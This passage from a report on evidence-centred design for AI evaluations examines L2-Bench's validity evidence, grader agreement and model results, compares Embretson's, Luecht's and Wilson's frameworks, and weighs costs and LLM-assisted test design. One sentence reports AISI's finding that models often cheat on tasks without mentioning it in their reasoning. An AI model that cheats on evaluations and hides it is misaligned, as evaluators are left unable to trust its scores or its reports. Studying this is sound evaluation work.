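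Some criteria also require evidence that the work product doesn't contain. One sub-competency for conversation partners includes an 8-point criterion that the model responds "in real time". The grader sees only the text of a single reply, which doesn't show how long the reply took.

### Asking practitioners about the tasks

Raters scored the realism of L2-Bench's tasks and the adequacy of its criteria from 1 to 5. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* reports the pilot, in which 39 postgraduate students, only eight of whom had taught before, rated 325 tasks. The main study had 221 practitioners from 45 countries, after the team excluded 20 people for careless or suspicious ratings. Most had more than ten years' experience in education, and just over half worked in five European countries.

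| | Pilot | Main study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks rated | 325 | 474 |
| Ratings | 1,128 | 1,447 |
| Average for realism | 4.24 | 4.42 |
| Average for criteria | 3.93 | 4.18 |
| Internal consistency of the criteria ratings | 0.95 | 0.61 |

These averages are good evidence that practitioners recognise the tasks as part of their work. The evidence for the claims about the construct is weaker. In the pilot, agreement between raters on the criteria was −0.01, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the internal consistency of the ratings, which shows whether they rise and fall together across tasks, was 0.95. The pilot paper presents this as early evidence that the tasks measure the same underlying construct.

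Strict and generous raters would produce the same pattern. Suppose three people rate ten tasks, and one gives every task a 5, another a 4 and the third a 3. Internal consistency would be a perfect 1, because each rater treats all the tasks alike. Agreement would be below zero, because no two people give a task the same rating. Neither number depends on what the tasks measure. Raters in the main study did differ in strictness, which accounts for 27% of the variance in ratings of realism and 33% in ratings of criteria. The pilot team also filled in missing ratings with averages, which, according to the paper, may have raised the 0.95.

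Even perfect ratings would describe only the tasks. Teachers can say that giving feedback and planning lessons are different parts of their job, but finding out whether a model can be good at one and bad at the other requires results from models.

### How far to trust the grader

Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades every criterion in L2-Bench, using the reference answer as a guide. Edgell and colleagues compared possible graders with practitioners on 326 criteria. The main text reports an agreement score (kappa) of 0.746 for the chosen grader, but the appendix lists that figure for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.719 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both figures exceed the team's target of 0.60. The team chose Claude partly because it gave identical verdicts in three repeated runs.

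Practitioners agreed with each other much less, at 0.362 on a similar measure. Pairs of them gave the same verdict 89.8% of the time, but most verdicts were passes, so chance would produce agreement about 84% of the time. The lower figure doesn't show that the grader is more reliable than people, because the team compared the grader with the majority verdict, which evens out individual differences, while the 0.362 compares individuals with each other.

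The team designed the reference answers to earn full marks, but practitioners passed them on only 80.9% of the criteria. In a blind comparison, practitioners preferred the reference answer to Claude Sonnet 4.6's reply 51.3% of the time; the team had hoped for 70%. The preference was statistically significant only on tasks about learners' emotions, where it was 64%. The overall preference may have been weak because the reference answers also began as a language model's drafts. A model that scores below 100% may therefore have given a poor answer, or it may have failed a criterion that a good answer doesn't need to meet.

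### Results for nine models

Each model attempted all 1,000 tasks three times. The table also shows scores on 267 hard tasks and scores with a penalty for length:

| Model | All tasks | Hard tasks | Adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 73.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 84.1% | 71.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 69.9% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 68.5% | 81.7% |
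| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.2% | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.1% | 66.6% | 80.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.8% | 65.4% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.8% | 53.3% | 66.3% |
| Magistral Small | 50.7% | 40.1% | 53.3% |

The gap between the top seven models and the bottom two is too large for most doubts about the grader to matter. The order at the top is less certain. The margins of error are about 0.7 points, but they cover only the choice of tasks and variation between runs. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge that grading errors could explain the gaps among the top three. The grader also comes from the same family as the winner. A grader from another family agreed with it on 92.3% of criteria, which is reassuring, but the team hasn't yet fully checked for favouritism.

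The hard tasks are those on which each of the top three models scored below 80%. These models' scores on the set were therefore bound to be below 80% and are not separate evidence that the benchmark leaves room for improvement.

The context variables also give only weak support for the paper's suggestion that models struggle in schools with few resources. Only 3.9% of the tasks, or about 39, have a low-resource setting. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.7% on these and 86.6% on tasks set in well-resourced schools. That gap is smaller than the standard error for 39 tasks, which would be nearly 2 points, judging by the spread of the model's scores overall. GPT 5.4 did slightly better on the low-resource tasks than on the well-resourced ones. To isolate the effect, the designers could write each task twice and change only the resources.

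### Twelve competencies or one ability

All nine models were relatively good at planning lessons and activities, and weaker at conversation, feedback and evaluating students' performance. Differences between competencies accounted for 9% to 19% of the variation in each model's scores. Some competencies therefore have harder tasks or stricter criteria. A single general ability could produce the same pattern, just as one group of students can find algebra harder than arithmetic.

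Reversals in the ranking are better evidence of separate abilities. GPT 5.4 came second overall, but Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 beat it as conversation partners. But Edgell and colleagues recognise that a single reply gives the least evidence about conversation, and they plan to add tasks with several turns.

The choice of grader may also affect a model's profile. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 graded the same replies on a small subset of tasks, their rankings of 11 competencies had a correlation of only 0.196. Edgell and colleagues attribute this to pass rates so close to the maximum that tiny differences change the order. That explanation is plausible, but it also means this subset can't confirm the profiles.

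OpenLearnLM, a benchmark Lee and colleagues built around knowledge, skills and attitudes, seems to offer stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest of seven models on subject knowledge, at 66.3%, but had the highest average on practical teaching skills. However, most of the subject questions come from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, so the low score may partly reflect the language of the questions. The skills tasks also had little human checking. A language model wrote all of them, and an automated review rejected only 74 of 122,439.

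In *How capable is AI in language education?*, Edgell, Pattis and Knight (2026) announced the open release of L2-Bench's tasks, criteria, reference answers and scoring software, so outsiders can now study its structure. Nine models are too few for a useful factor analysis of 12 competencies, but other teams can add more. They could also give each model a guide to marking students' work, like the command reference in the invented network test, and check whether its scores rise only on evaluation tasks.

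### Other work that cites ECD

New AI benchmarks that cite ECD are hard to find. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, lists the Russian benchmark alongside ECBD. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) cites ECD to explain how test developers rule out other explanations for a score, but it uses factor analysis to rank models on existing benchmarks.

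In a more recent application, the AI system is the scorer instead of the examinee. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) compares essay-grading prompts written with and without ECD. The model scored 500 essays from 0 to 4. When the prompts had no worked examples, its scores matched the human scores 45% of the time without ECD and 54% with it. Much of the gain came from the weakest essays. Of the 101 that people had given a zero, the model gave a zero to 22 without ECD and 51 with it. The ECD prompt may have helped because of the method or just because it included more detail about what to look for.

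### Which steps each team took

| Part of ECD | Russian benchmark | L2-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competency model | Six duties from teacher standards, but no score for any of them | 12 competencies, each with its own score |
| Task model | Blueprint of topics and levels | Competencies and 33 context variables, but no matched tasks |
| Evidence rules | Answer key, all or nothing | Pass/fail criteria and a model grader, compared with people |
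| Measurement model | Percentage correct | Weighted percentage |
| Checks on tasks | Three expert reviews | Expert review and practitioners' ratings of about half the tasks |
| Checks on scores | One model, no item statistics | Nine models, repeated runs and alternative scoring methods |

The Russian team cites ECD but didn't carry out the whole method, and the L2-Bench team did more of it without calling it ECD. Neither team says how its competencies depend on each other or uses a measurement model that could reveal those dependencies. Neither has checked whether a high-scoring AI model helps real teachers or learners, and Edgell and colleagues explicitly leave learning outcomes out of scope.

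The Russian team could fill its largest gap by running a few dozen current models on the existing items. The results would show which items separate strong models from weak ones, and whether the three levels differ in difficulty as assumed in the blueprint. Testing whether a model can review a student's essay would still need a different kind of task.

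## Other frameworks for principled test design

The Russian teaching benchmark assumes that questions about applying knowledge are harder than questions about recalling it, but it could cite ECD without testing that assumption. Such predictions are central to some other test design methods. In *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025) group ECD with four related methods as "principled assessment design": Susan Embretson's cognitive design system, Richard Luecht's assessment engineering, Mark Wilson's construct modeling (the basis of the BEAR Assessment System) and Principled Design for Efficacy.

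### The assessment triangle

The National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) describes what these methods share as a triangle. Its corners are cognition, a theory of how people represent knowledge in a subject and become good at it; observation, the tasks that let people show what they can do; and interpretation, the methods for reasoning from the results. Each corner has to fit the other two. In the invented network test, a theory that good agents narrow down the possible causes would be of little use if the harness saved only the final report.

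The triangle doesn't include instructions for writing a task. The National Research Council's *Developing Assessments for the Next Generation Science Standards* (2014) presents ECD and construct modeling as two ways of turning the triangle into a working method.

Test designers started from cognition in reaction to tests that people valued only for what they predicted. Huff and colleagues quote the psychologist Jane Loevinger, who complained in 1957 that such testing adds as little to psychology as rules for boiling an egg add to chemistry.

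Principled Design for Efficacy, which Paul Nichols and Steve Ferrara helped develop, is the closest of the four to ECD. In a volume on school accountability, Ferrara and Denny Way draw on both methods to suggest additions to the usual process of building high school tests. According to Huff and colleagues, all the methods in the group define the construct from research on learning, record the reasons for every design decision, and treat testing as reasoning from imperfect evidence. Nichols's earlier framework, from 1994, had two parts that correspond roughly to ECD's task and evidence models. The observation design described the tasks and their demands, and the measurement design described how to turn responses into values or categories.

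### Embretson: predicting what makes an item hard

A cognitive design system starts from a theory of how people solve one type of item. In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, Embretson illustrates this with the matrix puzzles found on many intelligence tests. The examinee sees a grid of shapes with one missing and must work out the rules behind the rows and columns. In one puzzle, the width of a cross changes along the rows, its boldness changes down the columns, and each of three outer shapes appears once in every row and column.

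Earlier researchers had proposed that people try simple rules first and have to keep track of the ones that failed. Puzzles with more rules should therefore strain memory, and puzzles whose shapes don't correspond directly should require more abstraction. Embretson added features that make the shapes hard to see, such as fusing or distorting them. She then used people's answers to 90 puzzles to estimate how each feature affects difficulty, b:

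b = −2.142 + 0.715 × rules + 0.784 × abstract − 0.748 × fused − 0.373 × distorted

Here "rules" is the number of rules, and each of the other features is 1 if present and 0 if not. A similar equation gives discrimination. Together, the two equations predict that an examinee with an ability of 0 will solve about 87% of plain puzzles with one rule, 50% of those with three rules, and 27% of those with three rules and abstract relationships. Designers can make such predictions for a puzzle before anyone has tried it.

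The 90 puzzles came from 30 structures, with three versions of each that used different shapes. Embretson compared several statistical models with one that treated all the puzzles as equally hard. Giving every puzzle its own difficulty and discrimination improved the fit most, but required estimating 180 numbers. Giving each structure its own values gave 88% of that improvement with 60 numbers, so swapping the shapes made little difference. Using the features in the theory instead gave 48% with 12 numbers. The theory therefore explains much of what makes the puzzles hard, but it leaves out something about the structures.

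Fused, distorted and overlaid shapes also lowered discrimination, meaning the puzzles were worse at separating strong reasoners from weak ones. Embretson points out that designers could remove fusion and distortion to keep perception from affecting the scores.

For the network test, designers using this method would first write down the steps in finding a fault, and what makes each step harder:

1. The agent lists possible causes, which is harder if the complaint is misleading.
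2. It chooses a test that would rule out many of them, which is harder in a large network.
3. It reads the result and keeps track of the remaining causes, which is also harder in a large network.

In the invented results, misleading symptoms mainly hurt agent A and large networks mainly hurt agent B, so a predicted effect of 1.5 on b for either feature would fit neither agent. But both effects average close to 1.5 across the two agents, so designers who looked only at the averages would think the results supported their theory.

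The steps suggest where to look for the reason. A may accept the user's account in step 1, and B may lose track of the remaining causes in step 3. To test the explanation for B, the designers could have the harness keep B's list of remaining causes up to date. If the size of the network still matters as much, poor tracking isn't the reason.

### Luecht: holding tasks to a target difficulty

Luecht (2008) explains in a conference keynote that assessment engineering starts with a scale, on which designers describe what people can do at each of several levels. They then write task models for those levels in place of the usual test blueprint, and build several templates for each task model to control item difficulty. They use statistics for quality control, much as a factory measures its parts. At the time, developers were preparing applications for the American accountancy exam and two large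 tests for school students, AP and the PSAT.

Huff and colleagues describe how, in conventional test development, one team writes the items and another analyses the results, each with its own specifications. Assessment engineering makes the item writers responsible for difficulty by giving them a numerical target to meet. In *A Comparison of Traditional Test Blueprinting to Assessment Engineering*, Thomas (2016) set out to test this approach on four assessments from a large testing company. Thomas compared the difficulty calculated from each task model with the difficulty estimated from people's answers, to see whether the calculated values could replace the estimates in scoring.

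Designers of the network test would begin by choosing levels and targets, for example:

| Level | Invented task model | Target b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The complaint points to the faulty device in a small network. | −1 |
| 2 | The agent has to search 20 devices, with an accurate but vague complaint. | 0 |
| 3 | The agent has to search 20 devices despite a misleading symptom. | 1 |

The designers would then build a template for each kind of fault at each level and accept it if its difficulty is within 0.3 of the target. If the disabled-port template for level 2 comes out at 0.8, it fails, and they repair or drop it without changing the claim. If every template at a level misses, they should suspect that the task model is wrong.

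Checking templates this closely takes a lot of data. Even if the designers knew every agent's ability, and each agent had a 50% chance of success, they would need about 45 independent results to estimate one template's difficulty with a standard error of 0.3. They could get those results from several networks from the same template, but only if the networks are interchangeable. And if a template is easy for agent A but hard for agent B, it has no single difficulty for the designers to control.

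### Wilson: putting levels of understanding in order

BEAR stands for Berkeley Evaluation and Assessment Research, the centre that developed the system. Wilson and Carstensen (2007), in *Assessment to Improve Learning in Mathematics*, explain that its first use was in science classrooms, where assessment was part of ordinary lessons. Teachers therefore had to be able to score the work and act on the results. Wilson, in *Construct Modeling*, describes its four building blocks with a high school chemistry course:

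- **Construct map:** Designers arrange levels of understanding in order. For the topic of matter, students start by describing materials in everyday terms, then learn to represent them with chemical symbols, and later relate their properties to their atoms.
- **Items design:** Designers write tasks that should reveal those levels. One asks why two substances with the same molecular formula smell different.
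- **Outcome space:** A scoring guide assigns each answer to a level. A student who wrote that the atoms have different arrangements reached the second level, because the answer didn't connect the arrangement to the smell.
- **Measurement model:** A statistical or informal model converts the scores into a position on the construct map.

BEAR usually uses the Rasch model for the last step and displays the results on a Wright map, which places people and items on the same scale. Someone at the same height as an item has about a 50% chance of getting it right. Designers can use the map to check whether items fall in the order they expected. Wilson and Carstensen did this with 18 items from a German mathematics test. The order mostly matched their expectations, but arithmetic items that required students to formulate a general rule were easier than expected, a discrepancy they recommend investigating.

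A first construct map for the network test might have four levels:

| Level | Invented description |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent checks only the device that the user blames. |
| 2 | It checks devices one after another. |
| 3 | It chooses tests that rule out many causes at once. |
| 4 | It also tests whether the complaint is accurate. |

The designers would next write a scoring guide with a sample log for each level. The map fails if agents regularly show a higher level without the ones below it. Agent B may do this, since misleading complaints hardly affect it (level 4) but it does badly in large networks, which require level 3. Agent A has the opposite profile. Wilson advises taking a multidimensional construct one dimension at a time, so the designers would draw one map for searching a network and another for questioning a complaint.

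### How they differ from ECD

| | ECD | Cognitive design system | Assessment engineering | BEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | The claim a score should support | A theory of the steps in solving one type of item | Levels of performance along a scale | Levels of understanding |
| Main product | Linked competency, evidence and task models | Item structures with predicted difficulty | Task models and templates with target difficulties | Construct map, items and scoring guide |
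| Statistical model | Any that suits the claim | IRT with difficulty calculated from item features | A model that estimates item difficulty, such as Rasch | Usually Rasch |
| What data check | Whatever the designers choose to test | Whether features predict difficulty and response time | Whether templates meet their targets | Whether levels and items fall in the expected order |
| Main burden | Writing and defending the whole argument | Several studies for each type of item | Building and testing many templates | Scoring guides, sample answers and trained scorers |

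ECD is the most general of these methods. It allows measurement models ranging from a simple total score to a Bayesian network. Wilson's method is nearly as flexible in principle, but his construct map assumes a single dimension running from low to high. Embretson's and Luecht's methods predict item difficulty, so they need a statistical model that gives each item a difficulty.

Huff and colleagues see the differences in vocabulary as different routes to the same outcome, and Mislevy and Haertel list Embretson, Luecht and Wilson among researchers doing related work. But the frameworks differ in whether they require predictions that results could contradict. Embretson's and Luecht's methods require numerical predictions, and BEAR requires a predicted order. A team can fill in every part of an ECD blueprint without making any such prediction, though it can choose to make the same predictions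 about its task model variables.

Predicting difficulty correctly isn't enough to make a test valid, however. Embretson distinguishes construct representation, which concerns the processes and knowledge people use to solve the items, from nomothetic span, which concerns how scores relate to other measures. Predicting difficulty provides evidence only about construct representation. The designers of the network test could predict the difficulty of every simulated network and still not know whether high-scoring agents can repair real ones. A company choosing a helpdesk agent needs evidence for that wider claim, so it makes sense to use ECD for the overall argument and Embretson's or Luecht's predictions to test the task model.

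Embretson acknowledges that her method takes substantial work up front and works best for established item types. This is a disadvantage for AI evaluators, who often invent new types of tasks and may replace them within a year or two.

### What each would need from an AI examinee

Embretson's method needs a theory of solution steps that holds for the agents being tested. Researchers have tested such theories of human reasoning with response times, eye tracking and computer simulations. For agents, they could use command logs and the number of tokens spent on each task. An agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence, since AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it. Different agents may also need different theories. For example, an agent that collects every device's settings with a single script doesn't go through the three steps.

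Multiple-choice tests let people use the wrong options as clues to the answer. In *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, Yang and Embretson warn that if people solve quantitative items mainly this way, their scores don't support a claim about general reasoning. An evaluator can check whether a model does this by asking it the same questions without the options.

Assessment engineering requires both many different agents and task difficulties that stay stable as models change, but training can shift these difficulties. Once a small model had been trained to score almost perfectly on NetArena's planning tasks, the three difficulty levels no longer separated easy tasks from hard ones for that model.

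To use BEAR, designers need an order in which agents improve. Wilson's framework isn't limited to measuring people, and his examples include a volcano's tendency to erupt. Designers could test a construct map on versions of a model saved during training, like those in Hofmann and colleagues' study of adaptive testing. If the map is right, later versions should reach the higher levels without losing the lower ones.

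As of December 2026, no AI evaluation appears to have applied Embretson's system by name. ADeLe's demand ratings serve a similar purpose, but its scales are general and don't describe the steps in solving a particular type of item. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) uses AI to explain what makes exam questions hard for people. In it, language models compare many questions of known difficulty from two medical exams and describe patterns that distinguish the hard ones. Evaluators could do the same with questions that are hard for AI systems, but they would need to test any pattern on new questions before relying on it.

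## What the method costs and whether it pays

Most of the cost of ECD comes before anyone writes a question. Shute and colleagues call development cost one of the main barriers to using it widely, because designers need experts' time to get the models right. The savings should come later, when a team reuses a competency model or a template in another test. Published reports on a state science test in Minnesota describe the work ECD involved in more detail than any savings.

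### Fitting ECD into a state science test

Minnesota's test consists of illustrated scenarios with questions. Science teachers draft each scenario as a storyboard, staff at the testing company Pearson edit it, and state panels check it for content and bias. The questions then go through a similar round of drafting and review, followed by programming and a trial with students. SRI International, an American research institute, worked with Pearson, the state and the University of Maryland to bring ECD into this process.

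Haertel and Mislevy (2010) explain in *Evidence-Centered Design in Large Scale Science Assessment* that the team had to keep the test's existing question types and appearance. The competency model had a single variable, overall proficiency in science. The project therefore tried out ECD's tools for writers and did not rebuild the test from its claims.

The main tool was the design pattern, which writers could look up in software from the earlier PADI project. Vendlinski, Haertel and colleagues (2013) date the start of that software to 2001 or 2002 in *Using the Principled Assessment Design in Inquiry (PADI) System*. The project also produced a long series of technical reports, listed in SRI International's *Publications from ECDLarge*.

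| What went in | Amount | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 16 named staff at four organisations, plus consultants and an outside evaluator | Haertel and Mislevy |
| Software | Five or six years until it was fully operational | Vendlinski and colleagues |
| Design patterns | 12 | Snow and colleagues |
| Technical reports | 14, dated 2009 to 2013 | SRI International |
| Training | A workshop of about four hours, in which writers draft a storyboard | Haertel and Mislevy |

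Much of this effort went into inventing the tools, so a later programme should need less. The table also omits the total hours that staff worked, which is the largest item.

The team hoped to save writers' time. It reviewed old storyboards and found that each followed one of six story shapes, such as an investigation or a change over time, usually without the writer realizing it. At a workshop in January 2008, it gave the list of shapes to eight of 16 writers and asked all 16 about their experience. In April 2009, ten writers had an hour to produce a storyboard and one multiple-choice question. Six of them had been trained for half an hour on design patterns, which they could use or ignore.

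Snow and colleagues describe both studies but leave the results to the project's annual reports. Their main lesson is that giving writers more information and structure isn't enough to help them. The team had to learn how writers work, then adapt the forms and training to suit them.

### Later programmes

Pearson applied that lesson when it used design patterns for the science section of the GED, an American exam for adults who didn't finish high school. Some of the question writers had never used ECD, so Pearson's specialists wrote them an 11-step procedure, with a library of only eight design patterns and a chart that linked each skill in the exam to the relevant patterns. Writers had to describe their ideas on a planning form and get approval before they wrote any questions, then fill in the rest of the form afterwards. Vendlinski and colleagues report that writers who followed the steps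 used ECD successfully, but they give no figures for time or quality.

The College Board also used ECD to develop and revise its Advanced Placement exams for American high school students. Snow and colleagues mention this work but don't say what it cost. They attribute the slow spread of such methods in large testing programmes partly to cost and logistics, and partly to the difficulty of changing established practices while a test is running.

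### Paperwork, and writers who work around it

Critics complain about the number of forms and the vocabulary, and even the people who built PADI's software admit that it can confuse newcomers. They suggest starting with a single design pattern and leaving the technical templates to specialists. A small AI team could do the same by writing one page on its claim and evidence and ignoring ECD's terms.

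Ordinary test development also has hidden labor costs. Nichols and Fulkerson (2010) explain in *Informing Design Patterns Using Research on Item Writing Expertise* that writers often produce poor interactive questions, which professional developers then have to rework laboriously. To find out what good writers do differently, they recorded three experts thinking aloud for an hour each.

Their starting theory also suggests why writers might bypass a specification. Writers often don't produce a question step by step. They get stuck, and may get unstuck only by dropping a constraint. A specification is a list of constraints, so a stuck writer may drop one that the argument depends on. In the invented network test, suppose a writer needs a misleading symptom that points to a healthy device, can't think of a plausible one, and settles for a vague complaint. If this happens often, the test will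 provide little evidence about how agents handle misleading complaints.

The GED procedure guards against this by requiring approval before writing starts. AI evaluators can automate part of the check. A script could confirm that every complaint labelled "misleading" names a device with no fault, which would cost much less than a second reviewer.

### Designs that only look principled

A team can fill in every box of a blueprint with guesses. The result looks rigorous, but the team may know very little about how examinees solve the tasks. Shute and colleagues concede that ECD leads to excellent tests only if people apply it thoughtfully.

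Automatic checks can make the problem worse. Jaldi, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design*, had language models write exam questions for each level of Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals and measured, among other things, whether each question used a verb that suited its level. GPT-4's questions always did when it was given the more detailed prompts. But a question can begin with "evaluate" and still require only recalling a fact, so a perfect score on this measure is weak evidence that the questions require the intended kind of thinking.

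The best defence of ECD on this point is that a written guess can be tested. The designers of the network test wrote down that 80% of agents with good command knowledge also plan well, so someone can check this. If nobody does, writing it down has achieved little. *ECBD* therefore asks for supporting evidence, though it also raises concerns about expense and box-ticking.

### Comparing ECD with ordinary test design

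SRI's two studies don't show that ECD produces more valid tests than equally careful ordinary work. Such evidence would be the strongest reason to use ECD. The studies examined how the tools affected writers, and nobody compared the finished tests with an outside measure of students' ability. The groups were also very small. Even with a precise measure of quality, a study with eight writers in each group would reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or larger. With groups of six and four, the difference would have to be at least about 2 standard deviations.

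In a better study, researchers would give many teams the same claim, budget and deadline, and randomly assign half of them to use ECD. They would then run the same agents on every team's test and see which tests' scores best predicted performance outside the tests, such as success at repairing real office networks.

Running the agents would be fairly easy, but hiring the teams would be expensive. One gifted designer can make either method look good, so the sample size is the number of teams, regardless of how many agents take the tests. If the benefit of ECD equaled one standard deviation among teams, the study would need about 17 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting it.

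### Costs and savings with AI examinees

When the examinee is an AI system, item statistics and published questions can go out of date within months, so designers have to keep renewing them. Many teams would also have to learn some statistics first, since few of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed used any to compare results.

Experts' time remains expensive too. The L2-Bench team planned for 2,400 hours of work by language-teaching practitioners, or about 2.4 hours for each of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks. But a language teacher's duties change slowly, so the list of competencies should stay useful long after developers retire the nine models in the first results.

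Other costs are lower for AI evaluations than for school tests. A school testing company has to recruit students to try out its questions, while an AI evaluator can run an agent on a new task overnight and repeat the run as often as the budget allows. Evaluators can also use templates to replace leaked tasks with new ones.

A simple calculation shows when templates save time. Let F be the hours spent on the models and the generator, c the hours needed to write one set of tasks by hand, and v the hours needed to generate and check one set. After n sets, ECD has taken F + vn hours and writing by hand has taken cn, so ECD is cheaper when

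n > F / (c − v)

Suppose the designers of the network test spend 300 hours on the models and generator. Each set of thirty networks then takes 20 hours, compared with 100 by hand. ECD saves 80 hours per set, so it takes less total time after 300/80 = 3.75 sets, or from the fourth set on. If the company needs a new set every six months, the fourth comes a year and a half after the first. If agents have become so good by then that the designers need another 100 hours to add networks with two faults, ECD only breaks even at the fifth set. A team that will use the test once can't justify the method by the hours it saves.

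### Letting language models do the design work

Language models could reduce F, and several researchers have tried this. In *Developing a Multi-Agent System to Generate Next Generation Science Assessments*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2026) divided the design of science questions among five agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model. One agent listed the knowledge and skills in a US science standard. Others defined what would count as evidence, invented a situation, and wrote the task with its scoring guide. The last agent checked the task and could trigger up to three new attempts.

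Two science education experts rated 30 of these questions and 30 that people had written for the same standards. The table shows how many got the top rating:

| Quality | Written by people | Written by the AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the standard | 30 | 30 |
| Requires strategic or extended thinking | 29 | 30 |
| Doesn't assume a particular background | 27 | 30 |
| Relates to students' interests | 16 | 6 |
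| Draws out evidence that can be scored | 25 | 16 |
| Has clear language | 29 | 2 |
| Has a coherent picture | 30 | 2 |

The poor result for clarity came mostly from garbled text inside the pictures. The system drew the pictures after the last quality check, so the checking agent did not review them. A better image model or a check after the pictures are drawn might fix most of this.

The weakness in evidence matters more, because eliciting evidence is the point of ECD. Some questions included the instruction "answer the following questions" with no questions after it. In another, students had to analyse a model they were given, although the standard required them to develop one. Yet the experts rated all 30 questions as matching their standards, so a team that checked only for alignment would have missed these faults.

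The human-written questions came from a project that also used ECD, so the study shows how well an AI system carries out the method, but not whether the method improves questions. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how many hours the system saved or try the questions on students.

Models can also draft the list of skills that a task requires. Song, Shin and Yoo, in *Toward a Cyclic Evidence–Task Design Framework*, gave GPT-5.2 the written solutions of 29 South Korean students to 15 algebra problems and asked it to name ten required skills for each problem. Of the 150 suggestions, 53% were accepted by both of two experts and 75% by at least one. Asking for ten skills may have lowered these rates, since students solved the easy problems in about three steps, which may not require ten separate skills. The study also couldn't count skills that the model had missed.

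GPT-5.2 then wrote two easier practice tasks for each problem. The experts' average ratings were 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5. Four students who had failed the two hardest problems tried them again, with practice tasks that the experts had approved. Two solved one problem and three solved the other. The study had no control group, so a second attempt alone might have produced the same improvement.

The clearest gains come from essay scoring. Across all 1,500 essays in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, which came from three school grades, an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave exactly the same score as people at these average rates:

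| Type of prompt | Without ECD | With ECD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions only | 46% | 53% |
| Instructions with sample essays | 48% | 70% |
| Instructions to reason step by step | 41% | 51% |

ECD helped most when the prompt contained sample essays. The ECD version explained how the evidence in each sample led to its score, whereas a conventional prompt gives only the essay and the score. A fairer test would give both versions equally detailed explanations. Even the best prompt fell well short of the trained human raters, who agreed exactly on about 91% of essays. According to the paper, its procedure takes time and expertise that teachers may not have, and a prompt may work differently after a model update.

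Designers still need people to check what the models produce. Jaldi and colleagues found that language models were inconsistent and biased judges of exam questions compared with experts. The risk may be greater when a language model is also taking the test, because the model that writes the test and the model that takes it could overlook the same things. For instance, a model that tends to accept a user's account of a fault might never write a test in which the user's complaint is misleading.

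### How much of the method to use

Without a good comparison of the two approaches, advice on when to use the full method is a matter of judgement. A reasonable rule of thumb is to use it when a wrong conclusion would be harmful or hard to reverse, and the test either has to separate several abilities or will be reused over several generations of models. Both conditions hold for a security team that tests every new model before release to see how much it would help an intruder, and for a public benchmark that many buyers will rely on for years.

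For other evaluations, an afternoon on ECD's first questions is probably enough. The team writes down the examinee, the claim, the evidence it needs and the tasks, along with anything else that could produce the same score. A company comparing two helpdesk agents on thirty of its own networks can stop there and count the faults each agent finds. A developer running a quick check on every new version can do the same, as long as nobody later quotes the result as a measure of general troubleshooting skill.

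If the answers reveal a possible problem, such as the harness cutting off long command outputs, the team should investigate before running the test, even if it skips the rest of the method.
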